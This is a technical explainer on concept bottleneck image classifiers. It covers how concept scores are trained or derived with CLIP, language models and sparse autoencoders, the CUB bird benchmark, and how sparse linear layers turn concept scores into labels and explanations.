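# Concept bottleneck models for image classification: how they work and why their concepts are usually shared across all labels

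## What is a concept bottleneck model?

A concept bottleneck model is an image classifier that works in two steps. It first scores the image on a fixed list of concepts, which are properties that people have names for, such as "yellow body" or "curved beak". It then uses only those scores to choose among the possible answers, called labels. Researchers test most of these models on bird photographs, where each label is a species.

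An ordinary image classifier has no such middle step. It receives the image as a vector, which is a list of numbers in a fixed order. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has three colour values per pixel, so its vector has 268,203 entries. Each layer of the neural network turns one vector into another, and the last layer produces one number per label. Nobody has assigned a meaning to the entries of the vectors in between. Training adjusts all the layers together to make the final answer correct, which is called training "end to end", and nothing in that procedure makes any particular entry stand for the shape of a beak.

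A radiologist using a model that grades arthritis from knee x-rays might want to know whether it would still predict severe arthritis if it did not see a bone spur. She cannot test this with an end-to-end network, because no number inside it represents the bone spur, so she has nothing to change. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and propose building the network so that it does contain such a number. Researchers had already used this idea in 2009 to recognise faces and animals from named attributes, but end-to-end networks soon became more accurate than those early systems.

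### The definition

Write x for the image. A concept bottleneck model computes its prediction as

f(g(x)),

where g maps the image to k concept scores and f maps those k scores to the label. The second function, f, receives nothing else: no pixels, and no other vector from inside the network. That restriction is the bottleneck. In the knee model k is 10, and the concepts describe bone spurs, narrowing of the joint space and hardening of the bone at several places in the knee. In the bird model k is 112.

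Koh and colleagues build a concept bottleneck model by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to have exactly k entries and adding a training penalty whenever an entry departs from what a human annotator recorded for the matching concept. They trained g and f separately, in sequence and jointly, and the choice affects what the scores contain. The model needs human annotation only during training. Given a new x-ray, it scores the concepts itself. It therefore has two accuracies, one for the label and one for the concepts.

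In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 works on these models, over 80% of them concerned only with images, and still describe an encoder followed by a predictor that cannot bypass the concept layer. In one of their examples, the model wrongly gives the concept "bed" a score of 0.8 for a photograph of a living room. A user corrects the score to 0.0 by hand, which is called an intervention. The predictor then recomputes its answer from the corrected scores, which moves it from "bedroom" towards "living room" without any retraining.

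An intervention changes a concept score in the model, so its effect shows only how the model behaves. In an example from Koh and colleagues, a swollen knee may be good evidence of arthritis without being a cause of it. A model can therefore sensibly use "swelling" as a concept, and correcting that score can improve the prediction, but this does not mean that making a healthy knee swell would give the patient arthritis.

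The bottleneck also has drawbacks. All the information the model uses to predict the label has to pass through the concept scores. If two species differ only in a feature that no concept names, either the model confuses them or the scores carry information that their names don't express, which researchers call leakage. The model is also readable only from the concept scores onwards. The function g is usually a deep network, as opaque as any other, while designers keep f simple so that people can follow it. In Knab and colleagues' count, a single linear layer is by far the most common choice for f.

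### Two things it is easily confused with

Researchers can also look for concepts in a network that was trained without them. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) surveys methods for doing this. In a typical method, researchers collect pictures with stripes and pictures without, run both sets through the network, and record the vector that some layer produces for each picture. They then fit a simple classifier that separates the two groups of vectors. The direction from the group without stripes to the group with stripes is the "concept activation vector" for stripes. Researchers can test whether moving a picture's vector in this direction raises the network's confidence in the label "zebra".

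This classifier, or probe, learns separately from the network, so it may pick up a correlation that the network never uses, as Lee and colleagues point out. Probes can also be inaccurate. When Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes to a standard bird classifier, the probes got about 9% of the concept judgements wrong, compared with about 3% for the concept scores of a bottleneck model. Even a perfect probe would not answer the radiologist's question, because it is unclear how to alter the network's internal vector to change only the bone spur.

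The other kind of network that can be mistaken for a concept bottleneck model predicts the concepts and the label separately from the same internal vector. Its concept predictions may all be correct, but if the radiologist sets "bone spur" to zero, the arthritis grade doesn't change, because no path leads from the concept output to the label output. Koh and colleagues trained such a network on the birds, and it was the best classifier they tested. It misidentified 16.2% of the test photographs, compared with 17.5% for the standard network and 19.9% for the best bottleneck model. A designer who wants only a good label and a plausible list of features to print beside it therefore has no reason to use a bottleneck. A bottleneck is useful when someone wants to know whether the listed features affected the label.

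In a halfway design, f receives both the concept scores and the image. Editing a concept score does change the answer here, but f may also get evidence of the bone spur directly from the image. If so, the effect of the edit no longer shows how much the bone spur mattered.

### From scores to labels

For each label, a linear layer multiplies every concept score by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant. The total is the label's logit. Each label has its own weights and constant, so the example in Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, with four inputs and three labels, has 12 weights and 3 constants. The bird model, with 112 concepts and 200 species, has 22,400 weights and 200 constants.

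A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and two functions are in common use for turning logits into probabilities. Softmax makes the labels compete. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

probability of label j = exp(z_j) / Σ_l exp(z_l),

where z_j is the logit of label j and the sum runs over all labels. The probabilities add up to 1, so one label can gain only if others lose. The sigmoid function judges each label separately:

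probability of label j = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_j)).

No other label appears in this formula, and the results need not add up to 1. Some invented logits show the difference:

| Label | Logit | Softmax | Sigmoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldfinch | 2 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Yellow warbler | 1 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Crow | 0 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

If the warbler's logit rises from 1 to 2, the goldfinch's softmax probability drops from 0.67 to 0.47, although its own logit has not changed. Its sigmoid probability stays at 0.88.

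The right function depends on the task. Google's *Neural networks*, a chapter of its machine-learning course, uses softmax to choose one answer among several, such as apple, orange, pear or grape. When a picture can belong to several classes at once, Google tells developers not to use softmax and to fit a separate yes-or-no model for each class. A bird belongs to one species, so softmax suits species prediction. But several concepts, such as black wings and a curved beak, can apply to the same bird, so Koh and colleagues use the sigmoid to turn each concept score into a probability.

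### The bird photographs

The standard test dataset for these models is Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB). Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, collected photographs of 200 bird species from Flickr and had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk remove the unsuitable ones, leaving 11,788. Most species have about 60 photographs. Researchers train on 5,994 of the photographs and test on the other 5,794, according to *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023). Wah and colleagues note that some pairs of species, including many sparrows, are hard even for expert bird watchers to tell apart.

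CUB is useful for concept models because each photograph comes with 312 yes-or-no attributes. Wah and colleagues took the list from an online tool for identifying birds. The attributes fall into 28 groups, most of them about the colour, pattern or shape of one body part. The group for belly colour, for example, has 15 choices.

A single crowdworker, who was not a bird expert, judged the attributes of each photograph. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) describes how the worker marked each attribute as present or absent and graded their certainty from 1 (cannot see it) to 4 (definitely). These image-level annotations, made separately for each picture, are noisy. Koh and colleagues mention birds whose belly one worker called red and another called rufous, a reddish brown.

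To reduce the noise, Koh and colleagues used majority voting to give every photograph of a species the same attributes. For example, if workers saw black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow photograph was labeled as having black wings. They then dropped every attribute present in fewer than 10 species, because a model has too few examples to learn a rare attribute. This left 112 of the 312 attributes.

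As a result, the annotation is class-level, meaning that all photographs of a species have the same 112 values. The thousands of training photographs have at most 200 different lists of concept values, one per species. A crow whose wings are hidden behind a branch still counts as black-winged, and a female is labelled with the male's plumage if most photographs of the species show males. Koh and colleagues acknowledge these exceptions and regard the approximation as mostly true. Saralajew and colleagues have more doubts about it, having found that the class-level values match the workers' judgements of individual photographs only about 82% of the time. By contrast, two knee x-rays with the same arthritis grade can have different concept annotations. But the bird dataset became the benchmark, and papers such as *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still use its 112 voted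 concepts.

### Scores without annotators, and the question they leave

Few datasets have attributes like CUB's, and many newer models avoid the need for them by using OpenAI's *CLIP*, a network trained on images from the internet and their accompanying text. CLIP learned to match each image with the text that belonged to it, out of 32,768 snippets. It turns an image and a phrase into vectors that can be compared directly, so the closeness of a photograph to the words "yellow body" can serve as a concept score even if nobody has annotated any birds.

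Most models compute the concept scores once per image and use them for every label, whether the scores come from annotated training or from CLIP. A photograph of a goldfinch gets one score for "yellow body", and that score goes into the logits for goldfinch, yellow warbler and crow. Jiang, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models*, consider this a serious defect because, they write, sharing the scores makes it "impossible to isolate contributions at the label level". They propose a model that scores each concept separately for each label.

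The linear layer has a separate weight for every pair of concept and label, so "yellow body" can raise the goldfinch's logit and lower the crow's. Multiplying the weight by the concept's score gives the size of each effect. But the score is the only part of this calculation that depends on the photograph, and it is fixed before the layer computes any label's logit. Since the model uses the same concept scores for every label, it is unclear whether one can say what counted for a particular label.

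## How does the model score the concepts in an image?

The function g computes the concept scores, and researchers have built it in three ways. The first is to train g on images whose concepts people have annotated. The second is to prompt a language model for a list of phrases and use CLIP to measure how well each phrase fits the image. The third is to take a network that already classifies well, extract the features it has learned, and name them.

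### Training on annotated concepts

Koh and colleagues train their resized network on examples that each contain an image x_i, its annotated concepts c_i, and its correct label y_i. The loss function L_C measures how far a concept score is from its annotation, and L_Y measures how far the predicted label is from the correct one. The score for a particular concept k is g_k(x).

Independent training fits the two functions separately:

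g minimises Σ_i Σ_k L_C(g_k(x_i), c_ik)

f minimises Σ_i L_Y(f(c_i), y_i)

Here f learns only from the annotations and first receives a predicted score when the finished model is in use. Sequential training fits g in the same way, freezes it, and then fits f to its output:

f minimises Σ_i L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i)

Joint training adjusts both functions at once:

f and g minimise Σ_i [ L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i) + λ Σ_k L_C(g_k(x_i), c_ik) ]

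Suppose g often mistakes a rufous belly for a red one. With independent training, f trains only on correct belly colours, so it gives belly colour full weight and the mistake carries over to the label. With sequential training, f receives the mistaken scores alongside the correct species, so it can learn to put less weight on the belly and more on the beak. Joint training also adjusts g to reduce errors in the label. The "red belly" score can then shift towards whatever helps to separate the species, which improves label accuracy but is one way that leakage arises.

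The number λ sets how much a concept error counts compared with a label error. Joint training approaches sequential training as λ grows without limit, and at 0 it ignores the annotations and produces a standard end-to-end network. Koh and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best label accuracy among those that still predicted the concepts well. This was 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds. The bird value gives the concepts more total weight than it suggests, because the formula adds up 112 concept losses for every label loss.

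| Training | Species wrong | Bird concepts wrong | Knee grade error | Knee concept error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Standard network | 17.5% | – | 0.441 | – |

The knee columns give root mean square errors for a grade that runs from 0 to 3. On the knees, the bottleneck did not increase the error, and the sequential and joint models did slightly better than the standard network. On the birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 6 to 7 percentage points, but joint training recovered most of that loss. With 112 concepts, a concept error of 3.4% means an average of almost four wrong attributes per photograph.

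In the sequential and joint models, f receives each concept score before the sigmoid turns it into a probability. When Koh and colleagues gave the joint model's f the probabilities instead, its error on the bird images rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspect that the sigmoid makes training harder because it squashes large differences between scores.

The two tasks differ in how well the concepts determine the label. Radiologists use the ten knee concepts directly when they grade arthritis, so a model that gets them right has most of what it needs. With only a quarter of the training data, the sequential knee model did about as well as a standard network trained on all of it. Koh and colleagues also worked out a simplified case that suggests why. Suppose the input has d entries that follow a normal distribution, K concepts depend linearly on the input, and the label depends linearly on the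 concepts, with some random noise added at each step. Compare the errors of an independent bottleneck and a standard model, leaving out the part that noise makes unavoidable. As the number of training examples grows, the ratio of the first to the second is at most

((K/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where σ_C² is the variance of the noise in the concepts and σ_Y² the variance of the noise in the label. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and concept noise a tenth as large as label noise, the bound is 0.1, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the standard model's avoidable error. Real images don't satisfy these assumptions, but the formula fits the knee result: a bottleneck helps most when a few clean concepts stand between a large input and a noisy label.

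The drawback is that somebody has to choose the concepts and annotate the training images with them. Anyone who adds a concept later has to annotate the images for that concept too.

### Scoring phrases with CLIP

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, first reduce the annotation and then remove it. They leave an existing network unchanged and work with the vector h(x) that it produces for an image. For a concept such as stripes, they take 50 pairs of images with and without stripes, from any dataset, and compute a concept activation vector c_k as described earlier. The score of a new image is

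s_k = ⟨h(x), c_k⟩ / ‖c_k‖²

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. Dividing by the squared length of c_k stops a long concept vector from producing high scores just because it is long. The new label layer receives only these scores, so they affect the answer, unlike the output of an ordinary probe. On the bird photographs, an ordinary concept bottleneck model needed about 20 times as many annotations as this one to reach similar accuracy.

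Yuksekgonul and colleagues avoid the need for example images by replacing c_k with CLIP's vector for a phrase. Since CLIP was trained to bring the vectors of matching images and texts together, the vector for the word "stripes" should point roughly the same way as the vectors for images of striped things. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) explains that if the phrase vector has length 1, its dot product with the image vector equals the length of the image vector times the cosine of the angle between the two. For example, the image vector (3, 4) has length 5. The phrase vector (0.6, 0.8) points in the same direction and scores 5, while the phrase vector (1, 0) scores 3. Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of entries, but the calculation is the same. The score only shows that a phrase fits one image better than another. It isn't a probability, and no particular value marks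 a concept as present.

The phrases came from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts. For each label, Yuksekgonul and colleagues collected whatever ConceptNet lists as a part, a property, a material or a broader category of it, such as "whiskers" for a cat. They tested the result on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small everyday pictures with 10 and 100 labels:

| Model | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
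| --- | --- | --- |
| Original network | 88.8% | 70.1% |
| Concepts from example images | 77.7% | 52.0% |
| Concepts from CLIP phrases | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| CLIP phrases plus a direct path | 87.4% | 69.1% |

The phrases gave higher accuracy than the example images, partly because there were more of them. CIFAR-100 had 527 phrases, but only 170 concepts with example images. The model in the last row recovers nearly all the lost accuracy by adding a second linear layer that takes the image vector directly and corrects the logits. This is the halfway design from the previous section, and it has the weakness described there. In ten tests, Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained a model on misleading pictures, such as tables that always had a dog beside them, then deleted the misleading concept's weight and rescaled the others. This raised accuracy by 9.3 percentage points in the pure bottleneck, but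 by only 5.8 in the version with the second layer, where information about the dog could still reach the logits directly from the image vector.

CLIP is less reliable for specialist vocabulary. Yuksekgonul and colleagues give the example of a "blue-whitish veil", which dermatologists look for when they suspect melanoma. For skin lesions, they therefore used example images to define eight medical concepts. They measured how well the model ranks malignant lesions above benign ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Compared with the original network, the concept bottleneck model's score fell from 0.963 to 0.947 on one dataset and from 0.821 to 0.736 on another. They describe both results as matching the original network, which is hard to accept for the second dataset.

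The phrase version also works only if the network is CLIP itself, because a phrase vector can't be compared with the output of an unrelated network. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, get around this by using CLIP as a teacher. They ask the language model GPT-3 three things about every label: which features matter most for recognising it, what people commonly see around it, and which broader categories it belongs to. For ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million photographs with 1,000 labels, this produced 9,087 phrases. Many were unsuitable, and five filters reduced the number to 4,380:

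1. The first deletes phrases longer than 30 characters, such as "white spots on the fur (in some cases)".
2. The next deletes phrases that are too close to a label's name, so that the model can't explain "cat" by "cat". Oikarinen and colleagues compare text vectors and delete anything with a cosine similarity above 0.85.
3. Near-duplicates go too, at a similarity above 0.9.
4. A phrase also goes if even the five training images that fit it best have low CLIP scores on average, since the data probably contain no example of it.
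5. The last filter runs after the concept layer has been trained, and deletes concepts that the network failed to learn.

To train the concept layer, Oikarinen and colleagues first compute the CLIP score of every training image for every phrase, which gives each phrase a list of scores, one per image. They then put a new linear layer on top of the existing network, with one unit per phrase, and adjust it until each unit's list of scores resembles the CLIP list for its phrase. To compare two lists, they rescale each to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cube every entry, and compute the cosine similarity. Cubing gives the strongest examples much more weight. An image 3 standard deviations above the mean counts as 27, while one half a standard deviation above it counts as 0.125. A unit for "red head" therefore has to respond to the reddest heads, and its response to the thousands of images with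 middling scores hardly matters. The fifth filter removes any concept whose similarity on held-out images is below 0.45.

After training, the model no longer needs CLIP because its own network scores the concepts. Its accuracy was 72.0% on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the original network, and 43.7% on a dataset of 365 kinds of places, compared with 48.6%. Oikarinen and colleagues describe it as the first concept bottleneck model at the scale of ImageNet.

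On the birds it reached 74.3%, which Oikarinen and colleagues compare with 59.6% for the post-hoc model. Most of that difference comes from the measured accuracy of the starting networks, not from the concepts. Both groups took a bird network of the same type from the same public collection, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured its accuracy as 61.2% and Oikarinen and colleagues as 76.7%. Each bottleneck lost about 2.4 points against its own starting network. The drop from the original network, measured in the same paper, is therefore a better guide to how much accuracy a bottleneck loses than raw accuracies from different papers.

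The filters had almost no effect on accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the model scored 86.3% with all of them and 86.6% with none. Oikarinen and colleagues expected this, since they designed the filters to make the model easier to read. The result also means that good label accuracy is not evidence that the phrases are good.

CLIP's judgements are a further source of error. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) compared them with existing human annotations on three datasets. It measured precision, the share of positive marks that are right, and recall, the share of true cases that are marked. CLIP scored 0.53 and 0.58 on the birds, but only 0.32 and 0.30 on Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple coloured objects. CLIP's training data must have included many examples of colours and shapes, so Debole and colleagues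 suspect that the pictures' artificial look caused the low scores. Grounding DINO, a network that locates objects from a text description, did much better on the birds (0.97 and 0.90) but also had low precision on Shapes3D.

A model can learn these errors and still predict the label. On Shapes3D, where the task was to say whether a picture contained a red pill, the label-free model scored 0.96 out of 1 on the label but 0.31 on the concepts. A model trained on human annotations scored 0.99 on both.

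### Finding concepts inside a trained network

The phrases that GPT-3 suggests don't depend on the images or on the network that has to recognise them. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) calls models that start from a given list "top-down" and models that derive their concepts from visual content "bottom-up". The argument for bottom-up models is that a list written in advance may leave out what separates the labels, or include things that no photograph can show. For example, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found that a language model had proposed "warm to the touch" for classifying pictures of skin lesions.

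Their Mechanistic CBM starts from a network that already classifies the images well. The entries of its internal vector a are hard to name, because a single entry often responds to several unrelated things. De Santis and colleagues therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a as a longer or shorter list h in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds a from h:

h = ReLU(W_E(a − b) + b_E)

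â = W_D h + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts the matrices W_E and W_D and the constants b and b_E. It minimises the average of

‖a − â‖² + μ Σ_m h_m

over the training images. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises every active entry of h, and the number μ sets how strongly. The cheapest solution is to describe each image with a few entries that each stand for something recurrent, such as a black mask across a bird's eyes. On the birds, h had 512 entries, of which fewer than 8 were active in an average photograph. With the rebuilt vector in place of the original, the network kept about 98% of its accuracy.

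To name each entry, De Santis and colleagues show GPT-4.1, a language model that accepts images, two sets of ten pictures. The first set contains the pictures that activate the entry most, with the relevant regions highlighted, and the second contains pictures that don't activate it. They ask GPT-4.1 to describe what sets the first ten apart without using the name of a label. After merging near-identical descriptions, they had 278 concepts for the birds and 2,648 for ImageNet.

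They have GPT-4.1 mark each named concept as present or absent in about 1,000 images, then train a new concept layer on those marks. This is Koh and colleagues' sequential training with a machine as the annotator. They could have used the entries of h as concept scores, but they regard each name as only a guess about what its entry responds to. The autoencoder therefore only suggests which concepts to look for and which images to mark.

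To compare models fairly, De Santis and colleagues control how many concepts each decision uses. For every image and label, they multiply each concept's score by its weight, ignore the signs, and count how many of the largest products make up 95% of the total. The table gives label accuracy when this number averages 5, and the mean accuracy over six settings from 5 to 30:

| Dataset | Original network | Mechanistic CBM, 5 concepts | Mechanistic CBM, 5 to 30 | Label-free CBM, 5 concepts | Label-free CBM, 5 to 30 |
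| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds | 76.7% | 73.7% | 74.2% | 58.1% | 71.1% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 61.4% | 67.6% |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 72.2% | 73.6% | 62.2% | 69.1% |

With about five concepts per decision, the bottleneck now lowers accuracy by 3 points on the birds, 4 on ImageNet and 6 to 7 on skin lesions. Under the same limit, the label-free model loses over 18 points on the birds. It lost only 2.4 in its own paper, where each label had 25 to 35 concepts with non-zero weights, so much of its earlier accuracy evidently came from adding up many small contributions. The extra concepts may not contribute what their names describe, since on the birds a Mechanistic CBM with random words for names did about as well once decisions used ten or more concepts.

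The method depends heavily on the model that names and marks the concepts. In a test by De Santis and colleagues, GPT-4.1 agreed with the crowdworkers' bird attributes 69% of the time when it judged 25 photographs at once, and 74% when it judged them one by one. The crowdworkers made mistakes too, so the true accuracy is unclear. Judging the ImageNet pictures one by one would have raised the cost from $370 to $9,250. Replacing GPT-4.1 with an open model, InternVL3.5, led to vaguer names and more duplicates, and ImageNet accuracy with five concepts fell from 72.2% to 56.8%. Naming can also go wrong in less obvious ways. For example, some concepts for ordinary moles described skin tone, probably because the highlighting drew attention to the skin around the mole.

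Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, also begin with a sparse autoencoder, applied to CLIP's image vectors. One model describes the 20 images that most activate each entry, and a language model condenses the descriptions into ten candidate phrases. The language model then rates each phrase from 1 to 10 for how visible it is and how well it separates the labels, and Gong and colleagues keep those that score above 6. In their example, "white bellies" gets 8 and "aquatic environment" gets 3, because a background is a shortcut that gives little information about the bird itself. They then build the vocabulary by repeatedly adding the remaining phrase that most improves the reconstruction of the image vectors, and they discard any phrase whose vector is a combination of those already chosen.

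The scores come from the reconstruction as well. If t_k is CLIP's vector for phrase k, Gong and colleagues write the image vector I as

I = Σ_k s_k t_k + ε

and search for the scores s_k that leave the smallest remainder ε. They then drop ε, so the label layer receives only the part of the image that the phrases can express. This differs from taking a separate dot product for each phrase. A goldfinch would have a high dot product with both "yellow body" and "yellow breast", because the two phrases overlap. In the reconstruction, once one phrase has accounted for the yellow, the other adds only what is left. The label layer learns a vector v_j for each label, and the weight of concept k for label j is the dot product of v_j and t_k.

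This model averaged 86.97% accuracy over 11 datasets, compared with 87.38% for a linear classifier that receives the full image information from CLIP. It was slightly more accurate than the linear classifier on birds, at 84.80% against 84.54%, but less accurate on skin lesions, at 81.39% against 83.18%. Gong and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose model lacks the terminology to describe skin lesions. In a study with 39 volunteers, its explanations for food were rated below those of LaBo, an earlier model that takes its phrases from a language model's general knowledge, probably because a cooked dish is hard to describe by appearance alone without naming it.

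An average loss of 0.4 points is small, but it was achieved with a very large number of concepts. Gong and colleagues say they want to explain each image with a few key concepts, yet their appendix shows that they searched for the best number of non-zero scores per image starting from 650. A weighted sum of 650 or more independent phrases can copy almost any of the 768-entry CLIP vectors, whatever the phrases mean, so it is unsurprising that the label layer does nearly as well as before. In a smaller test, accuracy had almost levelled off at a vocabulary of 300, which is still far more than a person could check for one photograph. De Santis and colleagues lose 3 to 7 points with about five concepts per decision, which is a better estimate of the accuracy lost when an explanation is short enough to read.

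## How does the linear layer turn concept scores into a label?

The linear layer computes the logit of label j as

z_j = Σ_k w_jk s_k + b_j,

where s_k is the score of concept k, w_jk is the weight of concept k for label j, and b_j is the label's constant. The weights form a matrix with one row per label and one column per concept. The goldfinch row lists everything that counts for or against "goldfinch", and the black-wings column lists how much black wings count for each species.

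Take an invented model with four concepts, three birds and constants of zero. The first row gives its concept scores for one photograph, and the other rows are the weight matrix:

| | Yellow body | Black wings | Red body | Cone-shaped beak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Goldfinch weights | 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Yellow warbler weights | 3 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Cardinal weights | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

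The three logits are

goldfinch: 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.7 = 4.0

yellow warbler: 3 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.7 = 0.3

cardinal: −2 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.7 = 0.0

The exponentials of these logits are 54.6, 1.35 and 1, so softmax gives the goldfinch a probability of 54.6 / 56.95, or about 96%. The other two birds get about 2% each.

Each product in these sums is a contribution:

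| | Yellow body | Black wings | Red body | Cone-shaped beak | Logit | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldfinch | +1.8 | +1.6 | −0.1 | +0.7 | 4.0 | 96% |
| Yellow warbler | +2.7 | −1.6 | −0.1 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 2% |
| Cardinal | −1.8 | 0 | +0.4 | +1.4 | 0.0 | 2% |

A concept with a large weight can still contribute little to a label's score. The largest weight in the matrix is 4, for a red body in the cardinal's row, but this bird is hardly red, so the concept adds only 0.4 to the cardinal's score.

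### Reading a bar chart of contributions

Papers usually explain a prediction by drawing one row of the contribution table as a bar chart. The chart for "goldfinch" would have bars of +1.8 for yellow body, +1.6 for black wings, +0.7 for cone-shaped beak and −0.1 for red body. These bars and the constant add up to the logit. The bars are in logit units, so +1.8 doesn't mean 1.8 percentage points. A long bar also doesn't necessarily mean that the concept favoured the goldfinch over other labels, since yellow body adds even more to the warbler's logit.

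De Santis and colleagues print such a list for a photograph of a great grey shrike. "Black mask across eyes" contributes 4.64, "gray body with white underparts" 1.75 and "white wingbars on gray wings" 1.6. Two more concepts together add about 0.5, and the other 273 add nothing. The total is 8.5, more than twice the goldfinch's 4.0, but the model gives the shrike a probability of only 70%. That probability also depends on the logits of the 199 other species, which aren't in the list.

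Many charts also contain entries that begin with "NOT". They appear because designers often rescale each concept's scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training images before applying the weights. A negative score then means the concept is weaker in this photograph than in the average training image, and multiplying it by a negative weight gives a positive contribution. For example, if "red shoulders" has a score of −1.2 and a weight of −1.5, it contributes +1.8, and the chart lists this as "NOT red shoulders". De Santis and colleagues also draw diagrams of the weights alone, where "NOT" instead marks a negative weight.

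Such entries are arithmetically correct but explain the label poorly, because most birds lack red shoulders. In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) measured how often they appeared among the five largest contributions for each bird photograph. They made up 23% of those contributions for the label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues, and 0.6% for VLG-CBM, whose concept layer learns from Grounding DINO's annotations.

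A contribution list can help find the cause of a mistake. In one of De Santis and colleagues' examples, the model misclassified a skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma, and its list included "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", which the lesion didn't have. Setting that concept's score to zero corrected the prediction.

### How much the top of the list leaves out

The invented model has four concepts, so its chart can show all of them. Real models have hundreds or thousands, and papers typically show the top five and combine the rest as "sum of other concepts". This last entry can be larger than everything above it. For one bird photograph, Srivastava and colleagues show that the five largest contributions in the LaBo model were 0.02 each, while the remaining concepts together added 41.25.

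To test whether the top five concepts are enough, they kept only the five largest weights for each bird species and checked how many predictions changed. In LaBo 81% changed, and in the label-free model 49%. For these two models, the top five concepts alone would therefore often give a different label from the one the full model predicted. In VLG-CBM only 0.12% of predictions changed, which is unsurprising because Srivastava and colleagues had trained it to use about five concepts per label.

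Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, found the same problem in ordinary networks. The last layer of their ImageNet network used 2,048 unnamed features for each label and was 74.0% accurate. With only the ten most heavily weighted features per label, accuracy fell to 58.5%. With only those ten removed, it was still 55.2%, so the top ten were neither sufficient nor necessary. They then trained a new last layer with far fewer weights. It was 72.2% accurate with all its features, 69.8% with only the top ten per label, and 10.8% without those ten.

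### How training sets weights to zero

A concept drops out of a label's explanation completely only if its weight is exactly zero. Ordinary training almost never produces exact zeros, because even an irrelevant concept helps a little on some training images. Designers therefore add a penalty on the weights to the training loss, which becomes

(average cross-entropy) + λ R(W).

Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. For the goldfinch above, the cross-entropy is about 0.04. R(W) is the penalty, and the number λ sets its strength.

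The L1 penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values, Σ |w_jk|, and the L2 penalty is the sum of their squares, Σ w_jk². For the three birds, the L1 penalty is 21 and the L2 penalty is 49, of which 16 comes from the cardinal's weight of 4 for a red body. Reducing a weight from 2.1 to 2.0 lowers the L1 penalty by 0.1 and the L2 penalty by 0.41. Reducing a weight from 0.1 to 0 also lowers the L1 penalty by 0.1, but it lowers the L2 penalty by only 0.01. The L2 penalty therefore shrinks large weights but has almost no effect on small ones, whereas the L1 penalty pushes weights of any size toward zero equally strongly.

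A case with a single weight makes the difference exact. Suppose the best weight without a penalty is a, and moving to another value w raises the loss by (w − a)²/2. Adding λw²/2 moves the best weight to a/(1 + λ), which is zero only if a was already zero. Adding λ|w| moves it towards zero by λ, and it stops at zero if a is no larger than λ. With λ = 0.5:

| Weight without penalty | With L2 | With L1 |
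| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

The elastic net combines the two:

R(W) = α Σ |w_jk| + (1 − α) ½ Σ w_jk².

The penalty is pure L1 at α = 1 and pure L2 at α = 0. De Santis and colleagues use 0.99, so their penalty is almost entirely L1. The small L2 part matters when two concepts are near-duplicates. If "yellow body" and "yellow breast" always had the same score, weights of 2 and 0 would give the same output as weights of 1 and 1, with the same L1 penalty. The sum of squares is 4 for the first pair and 2 for the second, so the L2 part favours splitting the weight between the two concepts.

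The concept scores also need rescaling because the penalty discourages large weights. A concept whose scores vary little from photograph to photograph needs a large weight to affect the label, so without rescaling, the penalty would remove it just because its scores span a narrow range.

Designers choose λ by trying a series of values. At the largest value, every weight is zero. As λ falls, weights become non-zero a few at a time until the layer is dense. Wong and colleagues wrote a solver, GLM-SAGA, that computes such a series for ImageNet in hours on one graphics processor. In that series, about 20 features per label were enough for an accurate layer. VLG-CBM, Mechanistic CBM and the label-free model all use GLM-SAGA. To get exactly the number of non-zero weights they want, Srivastava and colleagues take the solution closest to the target and delete its smallest weights.

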